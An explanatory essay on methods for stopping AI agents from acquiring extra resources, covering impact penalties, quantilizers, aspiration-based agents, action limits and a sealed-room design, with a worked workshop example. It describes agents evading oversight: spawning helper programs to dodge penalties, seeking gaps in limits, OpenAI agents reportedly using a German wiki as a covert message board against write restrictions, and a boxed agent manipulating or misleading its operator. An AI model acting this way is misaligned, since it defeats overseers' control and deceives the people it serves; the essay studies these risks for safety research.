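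Language models don't always take account of a cost stated in their instructions. In *SimulCost* (2026), models choose the settings for physics simulations, and every attempt adds to the total cost. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases in which a model reached a good enough result early but kept looking for the best one, although its instructions said that all attempts counted toward the cost. In other cases, models chose much finer resolutions than they needed. Some made the opposite mistake and stopped before they found a lower-cost solution. These examples don't show that training models with a cost in the reward would fail, because here the cost was only in the instructions.

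### Penalties for side effects and new abilities

A penalty on resource use covers only the resources the designer thought of. Some researchers instead penalise an action for changing what the agent could do afterwards, even in ways unrelated to its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes two such penalties.

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalises actions that make desirable states harder for the agent to reach, which encourages it to avoid irreversible damage. But buying a machine mostly increases the number of states the agent can reach, so this penalty would do little to discourage the purchase.

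Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals in addition to the real one and calculates

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

R_AUP = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The action a₀ is a baseline, such as doing nothing. The scale can be the sum of the baseline values.

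Suppose the auxiliary goals in the workshop are making brackets, cutting pipes and keeping the floor clear. The agent could earn 5, 4 and 1 for them if it does nothing, or 8, 6 and 1 if it buys the second machine. The penalty is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, and dividing by a scale of 10 gives 0.5. The machine would raise the chance of delivering ten parts by 0.0475, so the agent should buy it only if λ is below 0.095.

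The penalty applies whether the agent wants the machine for speed, reliability, robustness or checking. It doesn't apply to a tool that is useful only for making the ten parts, because such a tool doesn't change how well the agent can achieve the auxiliary goals.

Turner introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP) and tested it in small grid worlds, where it led agents to act conservatively and keep their options open. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, it worked even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. To explain why, Turner gives the example of a robot that spills paint in a factory, which interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. He then applied AUP to more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. There, AUP added little computation and did not reduce performance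 on the intended task. But these are still closed worlds, and Turner says he does not present a method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

An agent might also get around the penalty by setting up another program to buy and run the second machine. If the agent couldn't redirect that program to make brackets or cut pipes, its own ability to do those things would hardly change, so the penalty would hardly change either.

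Overman and Bayati's method could help with this, because it replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. An overseer could flag the second program as suspicious no matter whose ability it increased. The method penalises an action according to how much its scores differ from those of a cautious baseline. It also adjusts λ automatically, raising it after harmful results and lowering it after harmless ones.

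In one test, a coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems, using a different amount of computation for each patch. About half the time, the researchers secretly instructed it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a smaller model acted as overseers. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0% of the problems but let a flaw through in 55.0%. With a target of 5%, the method let a flaw through in 5.0% and solved 14.3%, while always choosing the least thorough patch solved 12.0%.

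The method met its target but lost most of the benefit of the extra computation. The test measured security flaws, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent would stop acquiring resources. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an AUP penalty above the task, so the two don't have to be balanced against each other. In the paper's proof, the agent pursues the task only after it has made this penalty as small as possible. A workshop agent with this ranking would refuse a second machine, however useful it was. It might also refuse to start the first machine if running it changed more than leaving it off.

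### Choosing from what people ordinarily do

People who run workshops rarely take their neighbours' machines. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer that would inherit this restraint. It starts with a set of actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person is to take each one. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

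Imagine 1,000 equally likely plans for running the workshop:

- In 990 of them, the person uses the one machine in some way.
- In nine, the person buys a second machine.
- In one, the person takes a neighbour's machine without asking.

Suppose the ten plans with an extra machine rank highest. A maximiser would always choose one of them. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 picks from the best 100, so it buys a machine 9% of the time and takes the neighbour's 1% of the time. With a q of 0.01, it picks from the best ten, and these figures rise to 90% and 10%.

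A quantilizer can make any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original set, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of choosing from the set without ranking the plans. This holds for any kind of harm, even one the designer never thought of. Extra means still help in all four ways, but the quantilizer seldom seeks them if people seldom do. MIRI notes that this could also answer the objection about building a maximiser, as long as plans to build one are very unusual in the original set.

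Taylor showed that repeated choices are a problem for quantilizers. If the workshop agent chooses again every day, with a 1% chance of taking the neighbour's machine, it has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 250 days. If it chose from the original set without ranking, the chance would be 22%. If some harm required an equally unusual choice on three days in a row, the quantilizer could make it 1,000 times as likely. Choosing a plan for the whole year at once would again make any harm at most ten times as likely, but the designer would then need a trustworthy set of year-long plans.

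*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is likely to be safe even if nobody has inspected any particular apple. But the paper also raises the question of where a trusted set of actions would come from. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilizers among the decision rules it studies, so choosing at random doesn't by itself remove the concern about power-seeking. If most of the plans in the original set involved acquiring machines, a quantilizer would usually acquire them too. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply in Forethought's newsletter.

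*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* objects instead that any method that makes an agent optimise less strongly is likely to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts the agent's planning on every task, including harmless ones. The paper therefore doesn't expect such methods to be worth the lost performance.

Some recent experiments test a related idea, in which a system generates several options but does not always choose the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that as selection by score becomes stronger, the true quality of a language model's answers first rises and then falls, because the scores are imperfect. Relying less on the scores reduced this problem.

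The benefit was smaller in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots. The robot's usual policy completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and several softer ways of choosing among 75 candidate actions did about 8 to 9 percentage points better. The softest setting lost most of this gain, and no setting was best on both measures for every type of error. Both experiments test whether weaker selection limits the harm from a flawed score, but neither shows whether an agent would leave a second machine alone.

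### Aiming for a range

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe an aspiration-based agent, which aims for any result in a set of acceptable average results instead of maximising anything. Their example is buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most €1 each. At each step, the agent chooses among actions that keep an acceptable result possible and sets a suitable target for the next step.

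In the workshop, the designer might ask for a chance of success between 0.94 and 0.96. One machine meets this target and two machines overshoot it. But the agent could still buy the second machine, run both on about 95% of days and leave both idle on the others. Its overall chance of success would be 0.95. The method allows the agent to compensate in this way, by mixing an action that overshoots the target with one that undershoots it.

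The designer can rule out the purchase by accepting only results with at most one machine. Dima and colleagues also show how to limit the probabilities of particular events. For example, the goal could require at least a 95% chance of ten parts and at most a 0.1% chance of taking someone else's machine. Like a budget, these limits protect only what the designer includes.

An agent can also meet an average target with an extreme plan. If the target is an average of ten parts a day, the agent could make 20 on half of the days and none on the rest. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the total less variable.

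Many actions can meet the same target, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues propose disordering potential as one such criterion. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings if it tried. A machine that allowed 1,024 different sequences of events in a day would have a disordering potential of 10 bits. Two such machines working independently would allow about a million sequences, or 20 bits, so the agent would tend to avoid buying the second. This discourages extra means whatever their use, including checking, but only as a preference. Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of their safety criteria completely, because they want to avoid the unintended consequences of optimisation.

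The guarantee covers a finite world that never returns to an earlier state, and it requires the agent to know the probability of each result. A real workshop doesn't meet these conditions. Preliminary experiments suggest that agents could use trial and error to learn a version with a single measure.

### Many goals instead of one

People seldom check the same ten parts all night, although most have never written a stopping rule. A common reply to the paperclip argument is that people stop because they have other things to do. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) relates this to diminishing returns, because people generally prefer doing fairly well at all their goals to doing extremely well at a few. In the workshop, a second inspection would raise the chance of ten good parts by 0.018 × 0.1 = 0.0018. If the agent could use the same hour to raise its chance of success at another goal by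 0.05, it would skip the second inspection.

This explains how an agent divides the resources it already has, but other goals can give it more reason to acquire resources. At a price of 0.05, the second machine isn't worth buying for the parts alone, because it adds only 0.0475 to the chance of success. If the agent also had to deliver ten brackets a day and the machine helped equally with those, the total gain would be 0.095 and the agent would buy it.

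A competing goal restrains the agent from acquiring something only if acquiring it makes that goal harder to achieve. Suppose the agent also had to keep the workshop quiet, and a second machine would lower its score for quiet by 0.06. The total gain would fall to 0.035, and the agent would no longer buy the machine. People's concern for their neighbours restrains them the same way, but giving the agent a longer list of things to manufacture would not restrain it.

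Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models can balance goals over 100 steps, using two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one test, the model had to keep a level near a target while random changes lowered it by an average of 1 per step. Consuming a unit raised the level by 1 and earned 1 point. If the level rose more than 10 above the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit above the target, so it lost 110 points at 11 above. Consuming without limit was therefore a bad strategy even when aiming only to maximize points.

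The models often behaved sensibly for many steps before drifting into consuming far too much or pursuing one goal and ignoring another, even though they saw a separate reward for each goal at every step. Some runs succeeded throughout. With one level to maintain, the models had no trouble waiting when no action was needed, but they struggled to do so with two independent levels. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each test ten times per model and identified many of the patterns by reading the records, so the results are better evidence that these failures can happen than of how often they do, especially in newer models.

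## What does limiting an agent's actions achieve, and where does it fail?

Caps, thresholds and penalties are meant to give the workshop agent no reason to buy a second machine, but it can still buy one. If the designer instead removes its ability to place orders, the agent has to work with one machine, however much it would gain from two.

### The reward for finding a gap

In the earlier task, a second machine saves 40 of 100 steps, which raises the value of success from 0.37 to 0.55 with a discount factor of 0.99. While an action limit holds, the agent cannot get the machine and gains nothing by trying. It can still reach 0.55 by finding a method that needs half as many calculations. Greater skill is then the only way for the agent to improve, which is probably what the designer wanted.

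The limit doesn't change what the machine would be worth, because it breaks only the path from the agent's decision to the machine. If there is a gap in the limit, finding it is worth 0.18 per attempt. Suppose a search takes ten steps and succeeds with probability q. On a single attempt, searching pays if

0.99^10 × (0.55q + 0.37(1 − q)) > 0.37

which requires q to be above roughly one in five. If the gap stays open and the agent cares equally about ten attempts, the threshold falls to about 2%, because it has to search only once.

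A tighter limit can give an agent more to gain by getting around it. If disconnecting the agent lowers its success rate from 0.95 to 0.80, a way around the limit can raise that rate by up to 0.15. If the limit makes the task impossible, a way around it can raise the rate by up to 0.95, and looking for one can't lower the agent's chance of success, as with the OpenAI agents whose files were missing. A designer who limits actions therefore needs to check that the goals are still achievable, or to reward the agent for reporting that they aren't.

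Learning progress can add to the effect. An agent with four kinds of goal might pick 20% of its practice goals at random. If one kind is impossible under the limit, its learning progress is zero and it gets 5% of the practice. Suppose the agent then finds a gap in the limit and its success rate on those goals rises to 0.40, while learning progress is 0.05 on one other kind and zero on the rest. The agent now spends 76% of its practice on the goals that the gap makes possible.

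### Tools, budgets, connections and time

Designers can limit different parts of what an agent does. The table applies four such limits to the sales agent.

| Limit on | Example | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent has no command for starting another machine. | Starting a machine with that command | Other tools that have the same effect |
| Budgets | The system halts the agent after an hour of computing. | Using more than an hour on that system | Resources that nobody measures, and work that others do |
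| Connections | The agent's machine has no link to a network. | Direct effects on other machines, whichever tool the agent uses | Effects through people who use its output |
| Time | The system switches the agent off at noon. | Anything the agent would do after noon | Programs it has started and files it has left behind |

A budget that the system enforces is harder to exceed than one written into the goal. An agent told to use at most one hour may gain by using two, but if the system halts it after an hour, it has to get around the system to continue. But enforced budgets usually apply to each agent separately. If ten agents have an hour each and can share their results, each can benefit from ten hours of work.

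Connection limits cover the most, because the designer doesn't have to list every way of affecting another machine. They also remove the most useful actions. A time limit is simpler to set, but it stops only the agent. The administrator access that OpenAI's agents left behind in July was still useful to other agents after the original runs ended.

### How reach outgrows a list of permissions

A designer can check each permission and still miss what two of them allow together. Suppose the sales agent may read any file in the finance folder and may email the weekly report to clients. Neither permission seems dangerous, but together they could let it send clients everyone's salaries. With 20 permissions, the designer would have to consider 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, as well as the orders in which the agent could use them.

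Two agents that share a service can communicate if one can change something there that the other can read, even if the designer gave neither a tool for sending messages. A diagram of each agent alone would not include this path. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter describe how OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a message board in 2026, making more than 15,000 edits. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) adds that the agents' environment was meant to let them read the internet but not write to it.

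According to the law firm Steptoe, separate agents in security tests at the UK's AI Security Institute also used a public code repository as a message board. Most of the agents ran on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model.

People extend an agent's reach when they act on its output. An agent that can only write text cannot directly start a machine, but an engineer who runs a program it wrote may start one without noticing. The program can use whatever permissions the engineer gives it, none of which are on the designer's list for the agent.

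A limit that passed its test with one agent can also fail, unchanged, with a more skilled agent that is more likely to find an existing gap. Suppose the first agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the gap on each attempt. A test of 1,000 attempts would have only a 1% chance of revealing it. A more skilled agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance on each attempt would have a 63% chance of finding it in the same number of attempts.

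### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines an action limit with a goal limit. Its theoretical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent can only print text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The computer has no connection to the outside world, and no information can leave the room while the door is closed.

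The agent works in episodes with a fixed number of steps and chooses its actions only to maximise the reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to leave, the agent receives 0 for all the remaining steps before the door opens. A new episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again.

The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, when all the rewards it tries to maximize are already final. Cohen and colleagues conclude that power outside the room is useless to it, so the design is an exception to instrumental convergence. The agent may still seek power inside the room, including influence over the operator.

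Both limits are necessary. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent normally earns 0.6 per step, or 60 in total. If the agent were confined to the room but its reward were not episodic, it could persuade the operator to do something outside the room that raised its reward to 100 in every later episode. An agent that cared about ten later episodes would gain an extra 400. Without the room, even an agent with episodic reward could use a network connection to take control of its reward after five steps and collect 1 at each of the remaining 95.

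The room prevents the fast plan, which a deadline alone would allow. The room alone would still allow the slow plan, because the operator eventually goes home, but the episodic reward removes that plan's benefit. In the causal diagram, the agent's actions can't change the outside world during the episode, and changes after the episode can't affect the reward the agent is maximising.

### What the theorem proves

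These facts about the room aren't enough, because the agent acts on what it has learned about the world, which may be wrong. It starts with a very large set of possible models of its environment and updates their probabilities as it gains experience. At the start of an episode, it plans using the most probable model. Sometimes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions for a whole episode. The agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, and the chance of a handover falls towards zero over time.

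Two models can fit all the agent's experience and still imply different plans. The reward is the number the operator types in one model and the number stored in the computer's memory in the other. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both make the same predictions, which is the same ambiguity as with the number on the box and the number the camera sees. But an agent using the second model might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later change the stored number.

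Cohen and colleagues address this by making models less probable at the outset if they need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory gets a starting weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode can leave all outside changes until the episode is over, when memory carries no penalty. A model in which the agent's actions affect the outside world and then the current reward has to keep track of those changes during the episode. If that takes ten more cells and β is 0.1, its starting weight is ten billion times smaller, other things being equal.

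The safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which the reward for an episode does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. It states that

lim(β→0) P(from some episode on, the agent always plans with a benign model) = 1

The designer can bring this probability as close to 1 as desired by making the memory penalty severe enough. The proof compares the penalty with how strongly experience can favour wrong models. The chance that experience keeps favouring them over the true model by a factor of at least c is no more than 1/c. So if the penalty gives the true model a head start of more than 1,000 to 1 over all the models that need more memory, the chance that those models will keep overtaking it forever is less than 0.1%.

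A separate theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the human mentor would. Without it, the safety result would be less interesting, because an agent that did nothing would also be unambitious.

### What the proof assumes

The intelligence theorem requires the possibilities the agent considers to include the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting. This makes the design impossible to run in practice, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues call the design "wildly intractable" and hope that its principles will carry over to practical systems.

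The safety theorem also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* includes a small check of the broader idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory. It compares ten simulated control tasks, using the widest layer of a successful neural network as a rough measure of memory. A pendulum described by three numbers needed a width of 8, while a walking robot described by 24 numbers needed 1,600. But an easier walking task, also described by 24 numbers, needed only 400, so size wasn't the only factor. The paper presents these results as preliminary evidence, and they don't test the theorem's assumption about models that aren't benign.

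The room must work as designed, and nobody may tamper with the computer. The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum in each gap. A pressure rise in either gap would erase the computer's memory and set off explosives. The paper estimates that a large company could afford to build it.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorem sets no limit on how long the agent takes to become safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

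In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of an earlier version of the design, the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a related doubt. He argued that safety in the limit is easier to achieve than it sounds if one assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong first. An agent could learn from its mistakes that tampering isn't worthwhile, but this would be little help if the first mistake were a catastrophe. Cohen replied that his proof was meant to avoid relying on dangerous trial and error.

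### The operator goes home

The operator is the room's one intended path to the outside world, so the agent's influence on the operator matters even if the agent has no goals outside the room. In the same discussion, Wei Dai worried that the agent might talk the operator into a view of the world that justified giving the agent high rewards. The operator might then spread that view to other people. Dai thought there was a better than 90% chance that hypnosis or persuasion of this kind would be the agent's best strategy if the conversations were long enough.

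Cohen replied that the agent would have no reason to make such ideas spread or to help the operator gain power, so a catastrophe would have to be an accident. He thought such surprising outcomes were unlikely unless something was optimising for them, and suggested changing the set-up if operators came out hypnotised. Dai objected that repeated fixes could eventually lead to a catastrophic form of influence. For example, if one form in a hundred were catastrophic, ten different forms would carry a risk of about 10%.

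Cohen's reply is a good reason to think the risk is smaller than with an agent that wanted to influence the world. But it does not bound the risk, because the theorem covers only what the agent plans for, and what the agent says can still have side effects that it had no incentive to cause.

### The price in usefulness

The sealed room restricts the agent to tasks that an operator can reward before leaving. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes their symptoms and asks if they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, giving it makes the operator leave, which ends the agent's reward. In an episode of 100 steps, an agent that answers honestly at step 10 could lose up to 90 units of reward, so it would do better to say no.

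The agent also earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen suggested that a cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it outside and come back knowing more. Repeated visits would make the researcher harder to fool. This seems workable but slow. If each test took six months, the researcher could try only two proposals a year. Christiano expected that anyone relying on such a system would quickly be "left behind" by people with less restricted AI advisers.

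Ordinary action limits have a similar drawback. Disconnecting the sales agent gives its user 150 fewer successes in every 1,000 tasks. The limit is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents over those tasks outweighs the 150 lost successes. If one machine always finishes on time, the limit doesn't reduce the number of successes.

An agent could gain as many successes by getting around a limit as the user loses by imposing it. The more successes a limit prevents on a task, the more reason the agent has to look for a gap. On tasks where the limit prevents many successes, the user has a reason to loosen it too.

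Designers often allow exceptions to make agents more useful, as OpenAI did with the package server that its otherwise isolated agents shared. Tightening limits later takes time. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 while it strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring.
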